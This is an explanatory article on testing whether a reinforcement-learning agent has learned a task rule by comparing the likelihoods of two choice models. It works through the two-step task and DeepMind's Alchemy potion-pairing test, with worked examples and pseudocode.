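# Testing whether a reinforcement-learning agent has learned a task regularity by comparing two models of its choices

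## The question the test answers and the ideas it needs

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Its score measures how well it does, but often doesn't show whether it has learned a particular rule of the task, because a habit that ignores the rule may earn just as much. One way to find out is to compare two models of the program's choices. A researcher writes two simple simulated decision-makers that differ only in whether they use the rule, then checks which one gives a higher probability to the choices the program actually made. Cognitive scientists often use such comparisons to study human learning. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) applied one to programs trained on a video game about potions.

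The two-step task, a popular experiment in the psychology of decision-making, shows how two different strategies can get the same score. On each round, the player picks option A or option B. Option A leads to room 1 on 70% of rounds and to room 2 on the other 30%; option B does the reverse. Each room then offers two more options, which pay out with probabilities that drift slowly between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose a player picks A, lands in room 2, and gets a reward there. A player who plans using the rule that links options to rooms now tends to switch to B, which usually leads to room 2, while a player who simply repeats whatever came before a reward tends to pick A again.

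Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, simulated both players, each adjusted to win as often as it could. The habitual player won 55.8% of rounds and the planner 55.7%, a difference consistent with chance (P = 0.91). Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, ran similar simulations with 1,000 sets of drifting payouts and a wide range of learning rates and levels of randomness. Planning earned no appreciable extra reward anywhere in that range. The two players' choices still differ, because only the planner takes account of the route that led to the reward.

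How much we can learn from an agent's score depends on the task. When Akam and colleagues simplified the second step and made the routes more reliable and the payouts more extreme, the planner won 64.9% of rounds and the habit-based agent won 59.4%. Low scores are also ambiguous, because an agent may know a rule and still play badly if it plans poorly or cannot recognize what it sees.

### Agents, tasks and regularities

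An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to reach a goal. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a robot chef. The robot's policy is the function that turns each situation into probabilities for the available actions. When the pan smokes, for example, the policy might give turning down the heat a probability of 90%. Reward is the number that training pushes the agent to increase, such as one point for every dish served hot. An episode is one run of the task from a fresh start to its end, such as an evening's cooking in one kitchen.

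A robot trained in a single kitchen may be of little use in the next, where the pots sit in other cupboards. Meta-reinforcement learning trains it in many different kitchens, so that it learns each new one faster. Slow learning, over the whole of training, shapes how the robot goes about exploring any kitchen; fast learning, inside one kitchen, finds where this household keeps its pots. Wang and colleagues define meta-reinforcement learning by its result, as any process that makes learning faster, on average, with each new task drawn from the same family. (Authors divide up the time differently. For Beck and colleagues a trial is the agent's whole stay in one kitchen and may contain several episodes. For Wang and colleagues the episode is the whole stay, and it contains ten trials.)

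A regularity is a rule that holds in every instance of a task and that an agent could learn and use. Suppose that every sink in the robot's world has one hot tap and one cold tap, but the hot tap may be on either side. The robot has to find out which side it is on in each new kitchen. The pairing of hot with cold is a regularity, and a robot that has learned it needs to test only one tap to know about both. Wang and colleagues tested for a similar regularity in their game, that potions come in pairs with opposite effects.

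### From beliefs to choices

The robot cannot see which tap is hot. A belief state is the set of probabilities that a decision-maker assigns to the possible hidden states of the task, given what it has observed. Here the hidden state is either "left tap hot" or "right tap hot", and the robot assigns each a probability of 0.5 when it enters a new kitchen.

It runs the left tap for a few seconds and the water feels warm. Say that a hot tap feels warm this soon 80% of the time, and that a cold tap does so 20% of the time because the pipes run through a warm wall. Bayes' rule turns the old probabilities into new ones. Multiply the old probability of each possibility by the probability of the observation if that possibility were true, then divide by the sum of these products so that the results add up to one:

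P(left hot | warm) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

A decision-maker that knows the pairing can now infer that the right tap, which it never touched, is cold with probability 0.8. One that doesn't know the pairing learns only about the left tap from the warm water, so its probability for the right tap stays at 0.5. The test uses this difference in beliefs. The informed model is a decision model that uses knowledge of the regularity to update its beliefs. The uninformed model is identical except that this knowledge is removed.

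The agent under test does not need to compute an explicit belief state. Beck and colleagues point out that a policy can work directly from the history of observations. The belief states in the test belong to the two models, and the agent contributes only its choices.

To predict choices, a model must turn beliefs into values and values into probabilities. If the robot now needs cold water, let the value V of a tap be the probability that it runs cold. For the informed model the right tap is worth 0.8 and the left 0.2; for the uninformed model they are worth 0.5 and 0.2. Both models favour the right tap, the informed one more strongly. A model that always took the best option would give every other choice a probability of zero, so that a single slip by the agent would rule it out. Modellers therefore allow for some randomness, commonly with the softmax rule, which gives higher values a higher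 probability of being the choice:

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

The sum runs over all available actions b. The parameter β, the inverse temperature, sets how strongly choices follow values. As Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain, β = 0 means completely random choice, and as β grows without limit the rule always picks the best option. One line shows the effect for the informed model's values of 0.8 and 0.2:

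β = 0 gives the right tap 0.50; β = 3 gives it 0.86; β = 10 gives it 0.998.

The choice probabilities depend only on differences between values, so adding the same amount to every value leaves them unchanged. The agent also chooses a worse option less often the further its value falls below the best one, which is not true of every way of adding noise. For example, the simulated agents in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) settle on the best option and then err with the same probability however much better that option was.

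### Likelihood and relative support

Set β to 3 in both models. The informed model then gives the right tap a probability of 0.86 and the uninformed model 0.71. Suppose the robot meets this same situation in three kitchens and reaches for the right tap every time. To each model the three choices are like three tosses of a weighted coin, and the probability of the whole record is a product:

- informed model: 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.64
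- uninformed model: 0.71 × 0.71 × 0.71 = 0.36

These products are the likelihoods of the two models. The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gave to the choices the agent actually made. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the separate probabilities, here −0.45 for the informed model and −1.03 for the uninformed one; the number closer to zero is the better. In a real task the situation changes from one choice to the next, so each term depends on everything that happened before it:

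log L = Σ log P(choice t | history before choice t)

Logarithms turn a long product into a sum and keep very small likelihoods from being rounded to zero. If a model gives every choice a probability of 0.5, its likelihood after 1,100 choices is too small for a computer's standard number format to represent, but its log-likelihood is about −762.

A likelihood means little by itself, because any particular long record is improbable under any model that allows for randomness. The ratio of two models' likelihoods for the same record shows which model predicted it better, and by how much. Etz (2015) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads six times in ten. A fair coin does this with probability 0.205, and a trick coin that lands heads 75% of the time does it with probability 0.146, so the result favours the fair coin by a factor of 1.4. Both probabilities include a factor of 210, the number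 of possible orders of six heads and four tails, which cancels in the ratio. In the taps example, the probability that the water would run warm depends on the plumbing and not on the robot's beliefs, so it is the same under both models and also cancels.

Bayes' rule shows exactly what the ratio contributes. Applied to two models instead of two taps, it takes a form that Princeton University's *Model Fitting Workshop* (2022) sets out for model comparison:

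odds after the data = likelihood ratio × odds before the data

The three choices above give a ratio of 0.64 to 0.36, or about 1.8. Someone who began with even odds on the informed model moves to about 1.8 to 1 in its favour, and someone who began at 10 to 1 against it moves to about 5.6 to 1 against. The record multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, and in this sense the ratio measures relative support. Likelihoodists, a school described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, think statisticians should report the ratio and leave out the starting odds.

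Three choices are very few. If the robot had reached for the left tap in the third kitchen, the likelihoods would have been 0.10 for the informed model and 0.15 for the uninformed one, and the comparison would have favored the uninformed model.

### The steps of the test and what it assumes

In outline, a researcher does the following:

1. Write the informed and the uninformed model, identical except for the regularity.
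2. Collect the agent's choices, together with everything the agent could observe before each one.
3. Score the models. Take each through the record, updating its beliefs as the agent's observations come in, and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual choices. Then compare the two totals.
4. Check that the comparison can give the right answer, for example by simulating choices from each model and seeing whether the scoring picks the model that made them.
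5. Interpret the result as evidence about the regularity, within the limits that the checks have shown.

The order is less strict in practice. Wilson and Collins advise simulating the models before running the experiment, because if the models behave alike in simulation, that suggests the task needs redesigning.

The test works only if someone can state the regularity precisely enough to write it into a model, so it cannot be used to discover a rule that nobody has thought of. Stating the regularity is easy in an artificial task, because the designers wrote the rules, and much harder in a natural one.

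The agent's choices must also depend on the regularity. Before the robot has touched either tap, both models give each side a probability of 0.5, so its first reach leaves the ratio at exactly 1. Even after learning, a strategy without the rule can produce the same choices as one with it. Akam and colleagues found such strategies for their simplified two-step task. One of them learns fixed responses, such as "after a reward in room 1, choose A", and the usual analyses misclassify it as a planner. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* addresses this problem with a modified task that occasionally reversed where each option usually led, so that no fixed response of this kind kept working but a planner could still adapt.

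Finally, apart from the regularity, both models need to describe how the agent chooses reasonably well. Wilson and Collins warn against strawmen, rival models that had no real chance of matching the behaviour, but even two fair models can both be wrong in the same way. For example, a robot might have learned that taps come in pairs but have an arm that reaches more easily to the left. It will use the left tap more often than the informed model predicts, and with enough such choices the uninformed model will fit better, even though the robot has learned the rule. This mismatch between a model's assumptions and how the agent actually chooses is called misspecification.

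## The Alchemy test: does the agent know that potions come in opposite pairs?

*Alchemy* is a video game about turning cheap stones into valuable ones by dipping them in potions. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, released it in 2021 as a test of meta-reinforcement learning. As in the kitchens with two taps, the player has to discover new facts in every game, but some rules never change. They tested whether a trained agent used one of these rules, that potions come in pairs with opposite effects, by comparing an informed and an uninformed model of its choices.

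### The rules of the game

A trial starts with three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron on a table. Dipping a stone in a potion may change the stone and always uses up the potion. A stone is worth −3, −1, +1 or +15 points, which the player can read from the brightness of a marker on it. The player scores those points only by putting the stone in the cauldron, and can't take it out again. An episode has ten trials. Each trial has new stones and potions, but the effects of the potions stay the same until the episode ends, so what the player learns in the first trial is useful in the other nine.

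The hidden facts of an episode make up its chemistry. Each stone sits at one of the eight corners of an imaginary cube, and three coordinates, each −1 or +1, give the corner's position. A stone's value is the sum of its coordinates, except that the best corner, (+1, +1, +1), is worth 15 instead of 3. One corner is therefore worth −3, three are worth −1, three are worth +1 and one is worth +15.

A potion moves a stone along an edge of the cube to a neighbouring corner by raising or lowering one of the three coordinates. There are six possible effects, each with its own potion colour. If the coordinate already has the value the potion would give it, the stone stays where it is. For example, a potion that raises the first coordinate has no effect on a stone at (+1, −1, −1). In three quarters of episodes, some edges of the cube are missing. A stone can't move along a missing edge, so it may have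 to move away from the best corner before it can reach it.

The player never sees the coordinates. It sees a stone's size, colour and shape, and the way these match up with the corners changes from one episode to the next, as do the missing edges and the effect of each potion colour. Wang and colleagues count 167,424 possible chemistries, which is the product of three numbers:

- 48 ways of assigning the six effects to the six potion colours
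- 109 possible sets of edges
- 32 ways of matching the stones' appearance to the corners

The first number is small because the potions come in opposite pairs. Red always has the opposite effect to green, yellow to orange, and pink to turquoise. There are six ways to assign the three pairs to the three coordinates, and each pair can go either way round, which gives 6 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48. Without the pairs, there would be 720 ways to assign the six effects to the six colours.

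Suppose a player dips a stone worth +1 in a red potion and the stone's value falls to −1. A player who knows about the pairs can restore the stone's value with a green potion, even without having used green in this episode. Without that knowledge, the player has to try green to find out what it does.

The pairing is one of five regularities that Wang and colleagues list. Two others are that potions of the same colour have the same effects throughout an episode and that each colour moves stones in only one direction.

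The game has two versions. In the 3D version, the agent sees low-resolution images and moves a simulated hand, with 60 seconds for each trial. The symbolic version replaces the images with a list of numbers and the hand movements with a menu of actions. *Hands-on Alchemy*, Analytics India Magazine's guide to the code, gives the totals as 39 numbers and 40 actions. The agent can put any of the three stones into any of the twelve potions or the cauldron, or do nothing. Wang and colleagues ran the model comparison on agents trained on the symbolic version, where each action is a complete decision. In the 3D version, putting one stone into a potion takes a long series of small movements.

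### The reference agents and the scores

A reference agent is a hand-written agent whose knowledge of the regularity the researcher knows in advance. Wang and colleagues wrote three.

The ideal observer knows all the rules of the game but not the current chemistry. It keeps a belief state over all the chemistries. Before each move, it works through every possible sequence of actions and results up to the end of the trial, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Planning further would take too much computation. Wang and colleagues think that stopping there reduces its reward only slightly, since one trial is generally enough to rule out a large share of the chemistries.

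The oracle receives the full chemistry and only has to search for the best sequence of actions.

The random heuristic picks a stone at random and dips it in random potions until it is worth +15. It then puts that stone in the cauldron and starts on another. If the potions run out, it puts in any stone that has a positive value. It keeps no record of what any potion did.

Wang and colleagues compared these with two agents trained by reinforcement learning, called VMPO and IMPALA after their training methods. The VMPO agent contains a transformer, a type of neural network that can use earlier steps when choosing the next one. After it had trained on a billion episodes of the symbolic game, Wang and colleagues froze the network and measured its score on 1,000 test episodes.

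| Agent | Mean score per episode |
|---|---|
| Oracle | 288.5 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| VMPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random heuristic | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

The standard errors are all about 1.5 points. An episode would bring 450 points if every stone reached the best corner. The oracle scores only 288.5, so there are often not enough potions to get all three stones there. The ideal observer scores within about 4 points of the oracle, so a player who knows the rules loses very little by having to discover the chemistry.

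The VMPO agent on the symbolic version beat the random heuristic by about 10 points, or 7% of the gap between the random heuristic and the ideal observer. It did no better there than in 3D, so trouble with images or hand movements can't be the main reason for its low score. Wang and colleagues published these results in 2021, and later agents score far higher. In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) reached 272.85 after changing how the game represents potions and actions. Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach to Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, also beat Wang and colleagues' agents.

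The agent's use of potions gave a first hint of what was going wrong. The ideal observer used fewer potions in the tenth trial than in the first, because by then it had mostly learned what they did. The VMPO agent used more potions than the ideal observer in the first trial, and the number did not fall in later trials. Wang and colleagues also worked out how many chemistries were still possible after the agent's moves, and found that the moves had revealed most of the information about the chemistry, which the agent then failed to use.

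An agent that had learned the pairs could still fail in this way, for example by forgetting what the red potion did. Wang and colleagues therefore tested separately whether the agent had learned the pairs.

### The two models

Both models choose by one-step look-ahead, which means that they consider the state right after each possible action and don't plan any further. Before each choice, a model has a belief state over the possible chemistries. For every available action, it predicts which stones and potions would remain. It values each predicted result by adding up the points of the stones present, then applies the softmax rule to these values. Wang and colleagues describe this in words. If the model averages over the chemistries it considers possible, the value of an action a is:

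V(a) = Σ P(c | history) × (total points of the stones after action a in chemistry c)

The sum runs over all chemistries c. The two models differ only in the belief state, P(c | history).

After the red potion from the earlier example has taken a stone from +1 to −1, the informed model assigns a probability of 1 to green taking it back, so the expected gain from green is 2 points. The expected gain from the other four colours is zero, if the player hasn't tried them and no edges are missing.

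Suppose the uninformed model treats green as equally likely to have any of the five effects that red doesn't have. Two of these would raise the stone's value by 2, one would lower it by 2, and two would do nothing, so the expected gain is (2 + 2 − 2 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4. The other four untried colours have the same expected gain. If the agent then chooses green, the informed model will have given that choice a higher probability than the uninformed model did.

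Wang and colleagues fitted both models to each agent's choices by maximum likelihood, setting each model's parameters to the values that made those choices most probable. They then compared the likelihoods.

### The four results

The reported comparison covers four agents: two of the reference agents, the baseline VMPO agent described above, and a VMPO agent that also received the ideal observer's belief state as input.

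| Agent that made the choices | Model that fitted better |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | Informed |
| Random heuristic | Uninformed |
| Baseline VMPO agent | Uninformed |
| VMPO agent with a belief state as input | Informed |

The ideal observer uses the pairs and the random heuristic doesn't, so the comparison gave the right answer for both, even though the ideal observer plans to the end of the trial and the models only look one step ahead. The baseline agent's result resembled the random heuristic's. Wang and colleagues cautiously concluded that this was consistent with a policy that made no strategic use of the pairs.

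The two reference agents are extreme cases, though, because the ideal observer uses all five regularities and plans ahead, while the random heuristic uses none and doesn't plan. A harder check would be to test an ideal observer that knows every regularity except the pairs. If the uninformed model fitted that agent better too, we could be more confident that the comparison detects knowledge of the pairs rather than skilful play in general.

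### Why a win for the uninformed model says little about reasoning

The uninformed model plays fairly well. It tracks what each colour has done and lacks only the link between the colours in a pair. The random heuristic stores nothing and has no beliefs about chemistries, yet the uninformed model fitted its choices much better than the informed model did. A better fit for the uninformed model therefore doesn't show that an agent works out the effect of each colour separately, as that model does.

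Neither model describes the random heuristic, but the uninformed model may have won here because the informed model makes more confident predictions. Once red's effect is known, the informed model assigns green a high or low probability, so it scores worse than the uninformed model when the player picks potions without regard to their effects.

This explanation requires the inverse temperature β to be above zero, because at zero the two models must tie. The random heuristic's behavior gives some reason to expect a higher β. The heuristic never dips a stone already worth +15, and a model that follows values would also avoid this, since any change to such a stone lowers its value.

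The result for the baseline VMPO agent has at least two possible explanations, which the comparison can't separate. The agent may have learned what each colour did in the current episode without ever linking red to green, or it may have dipped stones more or less at random. Its score and its steady use of potions suggest random dipping, and Wang and colleagues had the same impression when they looked through its games. They could have tested this directly by adding a third model that chooses potions at random and puts a stone in the cauldron when the stone reaches +15.

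### The agent that received a belief state

Wang and colleagues gave the VMPO agent extra inputs to find out what limited its performance. In one experiment on the symbolic version, they trained and tested an agent that could see the complete chemistry. Its average score rose almost to the ideal observer's. It did not need to experiment, and its potion use did not fall over the episode.

In another experiment, the extra input was the ideal observer's belief state, which is the set of chemistries still consistent with everything that had happened in the episode. The agent scored a little lower than with the complete chemistry but much higher than without any help, and it used clearly fewer potions in the last trial than in the first. This is the agent whose choices the informed model predicted better.

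Wang and colleagues took the better fit as a sign that the agent made use of the pairs. That is a fair description of its choices, but the agent need not have learned the pairs, because its input was computed by an ideal observer that already had them built in. Once red lowers a stone's value, the observer rules out every chemistry in which green does anything other than reverse the change, so the agent's next input already includes green's effect. The agent has to learn how to read that input and act on it, which it can do without learning that red and green are a pair.

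The result is still a useful check on the method. It shows that the informed model can win on a trained network's choices, not only on a hand-written program's. It also makes it less likely that the baseline result arose because VMPO agents choose so oddly that the uninformed model would win whatever they knew.

Wang and colleagues could have tested learning better with a small change, by supplying a belief state from an observer that didn't know about the pairs. The agent would then have had to link red and green by itself. If the informed model had still fit the agent's choices better, that would have been evidence that the agent had learned the link.

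The extra inputs helped less in the 3D version, where scores rose to about the level of the symbolic game only when the agent also received the symbolic description of the stones and potions. Wang and colleagues inferred that the agent could manage the long sequences of movements but had difficulty connecting the information about the chemistry with what it saw.

They also changed the training while leaving the inputs alone. During training, the agent had to predict how many stones had each feature and how many potions had each colour. On the symbolic version, this brought its score close to the ideal observer's, even though it received no information about the chemistry during the test. This is the most interesting agent in the study for our question, because it played well and had to work out the potions' effects for itself. Wang and colleagues reported a model comparison for four agents,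 but not for this one.

### What a replication would have to fill in

Wang and colleagues describe the two models in a few sentences and leave out several details that could affect the result.

They don't report the inverse temperature, β, or whether each model had its own value for each agent. A low β would leave the two models almost tied, and a high one could let a few unexpected choices decide the comparison.

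They also don't specify the uninformed model's beliefs at the start of an episode. Without the pairs, a modeller can set these beliefs in more than one way. If each of the six colours must have a different one of the six effects, there are 720 possible assignments, and a player who has learned what five colours do can work out the sixth by elimination. The uninformed model would then gain some of the knowledge it was supposed to lack. If each colour can have any effect regardless of the others, there are 6⁶ = 46,656 assignments and elimination no longer works. An agent's choices could fit one of these models better than the other.

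Wang and colleagues show the likelihoods only as bars in a chart, without numbers. They call the fit "much better" for the random heuristic and clearly superior for the ideal observer, so we know which model fit better each time, but not by exactly what factor.

The last gap is how the model values putting a stone in the cauldron, which removes it from the game. If the stones on the table are worth +15, +1 and −1, their total is 15. If the value of a state is the sum of the stones still on the table, putting in the best stone lowers the value to 0, while putting in the worst raises it to 16, so the model would predict the opposite of sensible play. Fitting it to an agent that regularly puts its best stones in the cauldron would push β towards zero and hide any difference between the informed and the uninformed model. If the value also includes points already in the cauldron, putting in any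 stone leaves it at 15, the same as doing nothing. Wang and colleagues may have used this second version or treated the cauldron separately, but they don't say.

The appendices contain pseudocode for the three reference agents but not for the two models. The README for DeepMind's released code, *dm_alchemy*, explains how to install and run the game but doesn't mention the comparison. Anyone repeating the test would do well to try several reasonable versions of each missing detail and check whether the same model fits the agent's choices better each time.

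## Writing two models that differ only in the regularity

A choice model takes everything the agent has observed so far and returns a probability for each action the agent could take next. The researcher has to write six parts: the hidden states the task might be in, a prior over those states, a rule for updating beliefs, a prediction of what each action would lead to, a value for each predicted result, and a rule for choosing. The regularity belongs in the prior, so if the other five parts are identical in both models, any difference between their predictions comes from the regularity.

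For example, suppose a stone in Alchemy sits at the corner (1, 1, −1) of the cube and is worth +1. The player knows which corner it is and that this episode has no missing edges. Earlier in the episode, a red potion moved a stone to this corner from (1, 1, 1), where it was worth +15. The player now has one green potion and one yellow potion, hasn't used either colour before, and can dip the stone in green, dip it in yellow or leave it alone.

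### From hidden states to values

A hidden state is one possible setting of everything the player can't see. Here the player is only unsure what the colours do, so a hidden state assigns each of the six colours one of the six effects. In the full game it would also specify the edges and how the stones' appearance matches the corners.

The prior is the belief state at the start of the episode. The informed model's prior is uniform over the 48 lists in which red and green, yellow and orange, and pink and turquoise have opposite effects. Suppose the uninformed model's prior is uniform over all 720 lists that give each of the six colours a different one of the six effects. This is the one-to-one prior, and there are other ways to leave out the pairs.

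The model then updates by Bayes' rule. Each hidden state gives an observation a probability of either 1 or 0, so updating means crossing out the lists that don't fit. The observation that red lowered the third coordinate leaves 8 of the informed model's 48 lists, and green raises the third coordinate in all 8. The same observation leaves 120 of the uninformed model's 720 lists, and green has each of the five remaining effects in 24 of them.

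The model then predicts what each effect would do to this stone:

| Effect of the potion | Where the stone ends up | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the third coordinate | (1, 1, 1) | +15 |
| Raises the first coordinate | stays at (1, 1, −1) | +1 |
| Raises the second coordinate | stays at (1, 1, −1) | +1 |
| Lowers the first coordinate | (−1, 1, −1) | −1 |
| Lowers the second coordinate | (1, −1, −1) | −1 |

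The value of an action is the average worth of its results, weighted by how probable the model thinks they are:

V(a) = Σ b(s) Σ P(o | s, a) v(o)

The outer sum runs over the hidden states s, and b(s) is the model's current belief that the state is s. The inner sum runs over the possible outcomes o of action a, and v(o) is the value of o. In Alchemy, each action has only one outcome in a given hidden state, so the inner sum has a single term. In a task with random outcomes, such as the two-step task, the inner sum can have several terms.

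The informed model assigns probability 1 to green producing +15. Red and green account for both effects on the third coordinate, so yellow must have one of the other four.

- Green: 15
- Yellow: (1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 0
- Leave: 1

For the uninformed model, green and yellow could each have any of the five effects in the table.

- Green: (15 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 5 = 3
- Yellow: (15 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 5 = 3
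- Leave: 1

### From values to choice probabilities

The table applies the softmax rule to these values, with an inverse temperature β of 0.1.

| | Green | Yellow | Leave | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, exp(0.1 × V) | 4.482 | 1.000 | 1.105 | 6.587 |
| Informed, probability | 0.680 | 0.152 | 0.168 | 1 |
| Uninformed, exp(0.1 × V) | 1.350 | 1.350 | 1.105 | 3.805 |
| Uninformed, probability | 0.355 | 0.355 | 0.290 | 1 |

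This choice is diagnostic, meaning that the two models give its options clearly different probabilities. Picking green favours the informed model, which gives that option 1.9 times the probability that the uninformed model does. Picking yellow favours the uninformed model by a factor of 2.3, and leaving the stone alone favours it by a factor of 1.7.

The β of 0.1 is lower than the β of 3 in the taps example because stones are worth up to 15, while the taps had values between 0 and 1. Multiplying β by the difference in value gives 1.4 for green against leaving the stone, close to the 1.8 for the informed model's two taps.

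### The program

In pseudocode, both models use the same two functions. The lapse parameter is a small probability of choosing at random, and setting it to zero gives the plain softmax rule.

```
function choice_probabilities(belief, table, beta, lapse):
    for each available action a:
        V[a] = 0
        for each hidden state s with belief[s] > 0:
            for each possible outcome o of a:
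                V[a] += belief[s] * P(o | s, table, a) * value(o)
    for each available action a:
        p[a] = exp(beta * V[a]) / sum of exp(beta * V[b]) over all b
        p[a] = (1 - lapse) * p[a] + lapse / number of actions
    return p

function run_model(prior, record, beta, lapse):
    for each episode in record:
        belief = prior
        for each step in episode:
            p = choice_probabilities(belief, step.table, beta, lapse)
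            save p[step.action]
            for each hidden state s:
                belief[s] *= P(step.result | s, step.table, step.action)
            divide every belief[s] by their sum
    return the saved probabilities

informed   = run_model(prior_with_pairs,    record, beta, lapse)
uninformed = run_model(prior_without_pairs, record, beta, lapse)
```

The last two lines differ only in the prior, so the code shows that nothing else has changed. Both models are updated on the agent's actual choices. If a model would have preferred green but the agent chose yellow, the model receives the outcome of yellow and no new information about green.

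The lines inside the loop have to be ordered so that the model produces its probabilities before it receives the choice or the result. It's easy to break this rule by accident. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, needed automatic checks for it because a language model was writing their choice models. They require that a model give the same output for the same input and never use the choice it is predicting. They also corrupt the later part of a record and confirm that the earlier predictions stay the same. Finally, they ban negative positions in lists. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so a model that looks up "the previous choice" on the first step would get the final choice in the record.

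Some models contain internal randomness, such as noisy perception, and would fail the check for identical outputs. For these, Ostwald and colleagues average over everything the model might have perceived, either with an exact formula or with many random samples. A single sample would give a different likelihood on every run. They also recommend using the same code to run the task, simulate choices and compute the probabilities of recorded choices. A mistake is then less likely to affect only one of these uses.

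### What "not knowing the pairs" means

The one-to-one prior assigns each effect to exactly one colour, so every colour still has an opposite among the other five. The prior leaves out only which colour that is. The independent prior is looser. It allows 46,656 lists, including ones in which two colours do the same thing and some effects never occur.

In the example, the two priors give similar predictions. Under the independent prior, green might also lower the third coordinate, as red does. This would leave the stone where it is, worth +1, so the value of green is (15 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 − 1) / 6 = 2.67 instead of 3.

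The gap widens as the player tries more colours. Suppose the player knows what red does and then discovers that yellow raises the first coordinate, orange lowers it, pink raises the second and turquoise lowers it. The table gives the value of green for the same stone after each discovery.

| Colours the player has tried | Informed | Uninformed, one-to-one | Uninformed, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
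| Red | 15 | 3 | 2.67 |
| Red, yellow | 15 | 3.5 | 2.67 |
| Red, yellow, orange | 15 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Red, yellow, orange, pink | 15 | 7 | 2.67 |
| All except green | 15 | 15 | 2.67 |

By the last row, elimination leaves only green under the one-to-one model, so it agrees with the informed model. If the agent picks green at this point, its choice is no evidence about the pairs under the one-to-one prior but strong evidence for them under the independent prior.

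Comparing the independent prior with the original informed model changes two things at once, because the informed model also assumes that no two colours share an effect. An agent that had learned this rule, but not the pairs, could look informed merely because it reasons by elimination. Relaxing both models in the same way avoids this problem. If each pair takes any of the six effects regardless of the other pairs, and its second colour does the opposite of its first, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 lists. This gives two fair comparisons, 48 lists against 720 when no two colours can share an effect, and 216 against 46,656 when colours in different pairs can.

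| Prior | Lists | Value of green, yellow, leave | Probability of green, yellow, leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, no shared effects | 48 | 15, 0, 1 | 0.680, 0.152, 0.168 |
| No pairs, no shared effects | 720 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.355, 0.355, 0.290 |
| Pairs, effects may be shared | 216 | 15, 2.67, 1 | 0.650, 0.189, 0.160 |
| No pairs, effects may be shared | 46,656 | 2.67, 2.67, 1 | 0.351, 0.351, 0.297 |

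For Alchemy, the comparison of 48 with 720 is the natural starting point, since the game gives each effect to one colour. The other comparison is a useful check, because if the winner changes, the result depends on what the researcher assumed about elimination.

An agent might also start an episode unsure whether the colours come in pairs, and find out as it plays. In *Structure Learning in Human Sequential Decision-Making*, Acuña and Schrater (2010) studied people who chose between options without knowing which of two reward structures applied. Acuña and Schrater found that people learned the structure almost as well as possible, and that much of the behaviour earlier studies had called suboptimal is what a good learner does while still unsure of the rules.

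Such a learner is easy to add to the potion example. It puts half of its starting belief on the 48 paired lists and half on the 720 one-to-one lists. After red, the value of green is 9, halfway between 15 and 3. If the player then discovers that yellow raises the first coordinate and orange lowers it, 2 of the 48 paired lists (1 in 24) and 6 of the 720 one-to-one lists (1 in 120) still fit. That makes the odds on pairs 5 to 1, and the value of green rises to (5 × 15 + 5) / 6 = 13.3. This learner began the episode with no firm knowledge of the pairs, but its choices would soon look much like the informed model's. A researcher who wants to know whether training taught the agent the pairs should therefore pay most attention to the early choices of each episode.

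The rest of the prior has to be the same in both models, and it should match the game. Wang and colleagues generate the edges by drawing a number of restrictions from 0 to 3, each equally likely, and then picking a set of edges with that many restrictions. The complete cube therefore appears in a quarter of episodes, although it is one of 109 possible sets. A model that treated all chemistries as equally likely would give it a probability below 1% and greatly overestimate how often potions have no effect.

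### What one-step look-ahead leaves out

One-step look-ahead keeps the computation small. In the symbolic game it takes 40 predictions for each hidden state, one per action. Two steps take about 1,600 and three take about 64,000, and a deeper search also requires updating the model's beliefs along each imagined path. The uninformed model needs even more computation, because with the one-to-one prior the full game has about 2.5 million possible chemistries instead of 167,424. One-step predictions are also easy to check, as the potion example shows, whereas few people could work out by hand why a five-step search chose yellow.

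The main drawback is that information has no value in such a model. Wang and colleagues describe an ideal player as experimenting for much of the first trial, with many dips that leave the stone unchanged, and in later trials using only dips that change a stone's value. Under one-step look-ahead, a dip that is sure to leave the stone unchanged is worth exactly as much as doing nothing, because only stones count towards the value, not the potion used up.

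One-step look-ahead also undervalues any route on which the stone's value falls before it rises. Suppose that in a new episode the third coordinate can change only while the second is −1, which is one of the restrictions the game allows. The stone is again at (1, 1, −1), worth +1. To reach the best corner, the player has to lower the second coordinate, raise the third and then raise the second again. The stone is worth −1 after the first step, +1 after the second and +15 after the third.

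Suppose the player already knows that red raises the third coordinate and yellow raises the second, and has one potion each of red, yellow and orange. A player who knows the pairs can tell that orange lowers the second coordinate and should start with it. The informed model values orange only by its immediate effect, a drop to −1. The uninformed model, with the one-to-one prior, assigns equal probability to orange lowering the second coordinate, lowering the third, raising the first or lowering the first, so its expected value for orange is (−1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0. Leaving the stone is worth 1 in both models. With only these two options and β still at 0.1, the probability of choosing orange is 0.45 in the informed model and 0.475 in the uninformed model. An agent that uses the pairs correctly and starts with orange therefore gives slight evidence for the uninformed model.

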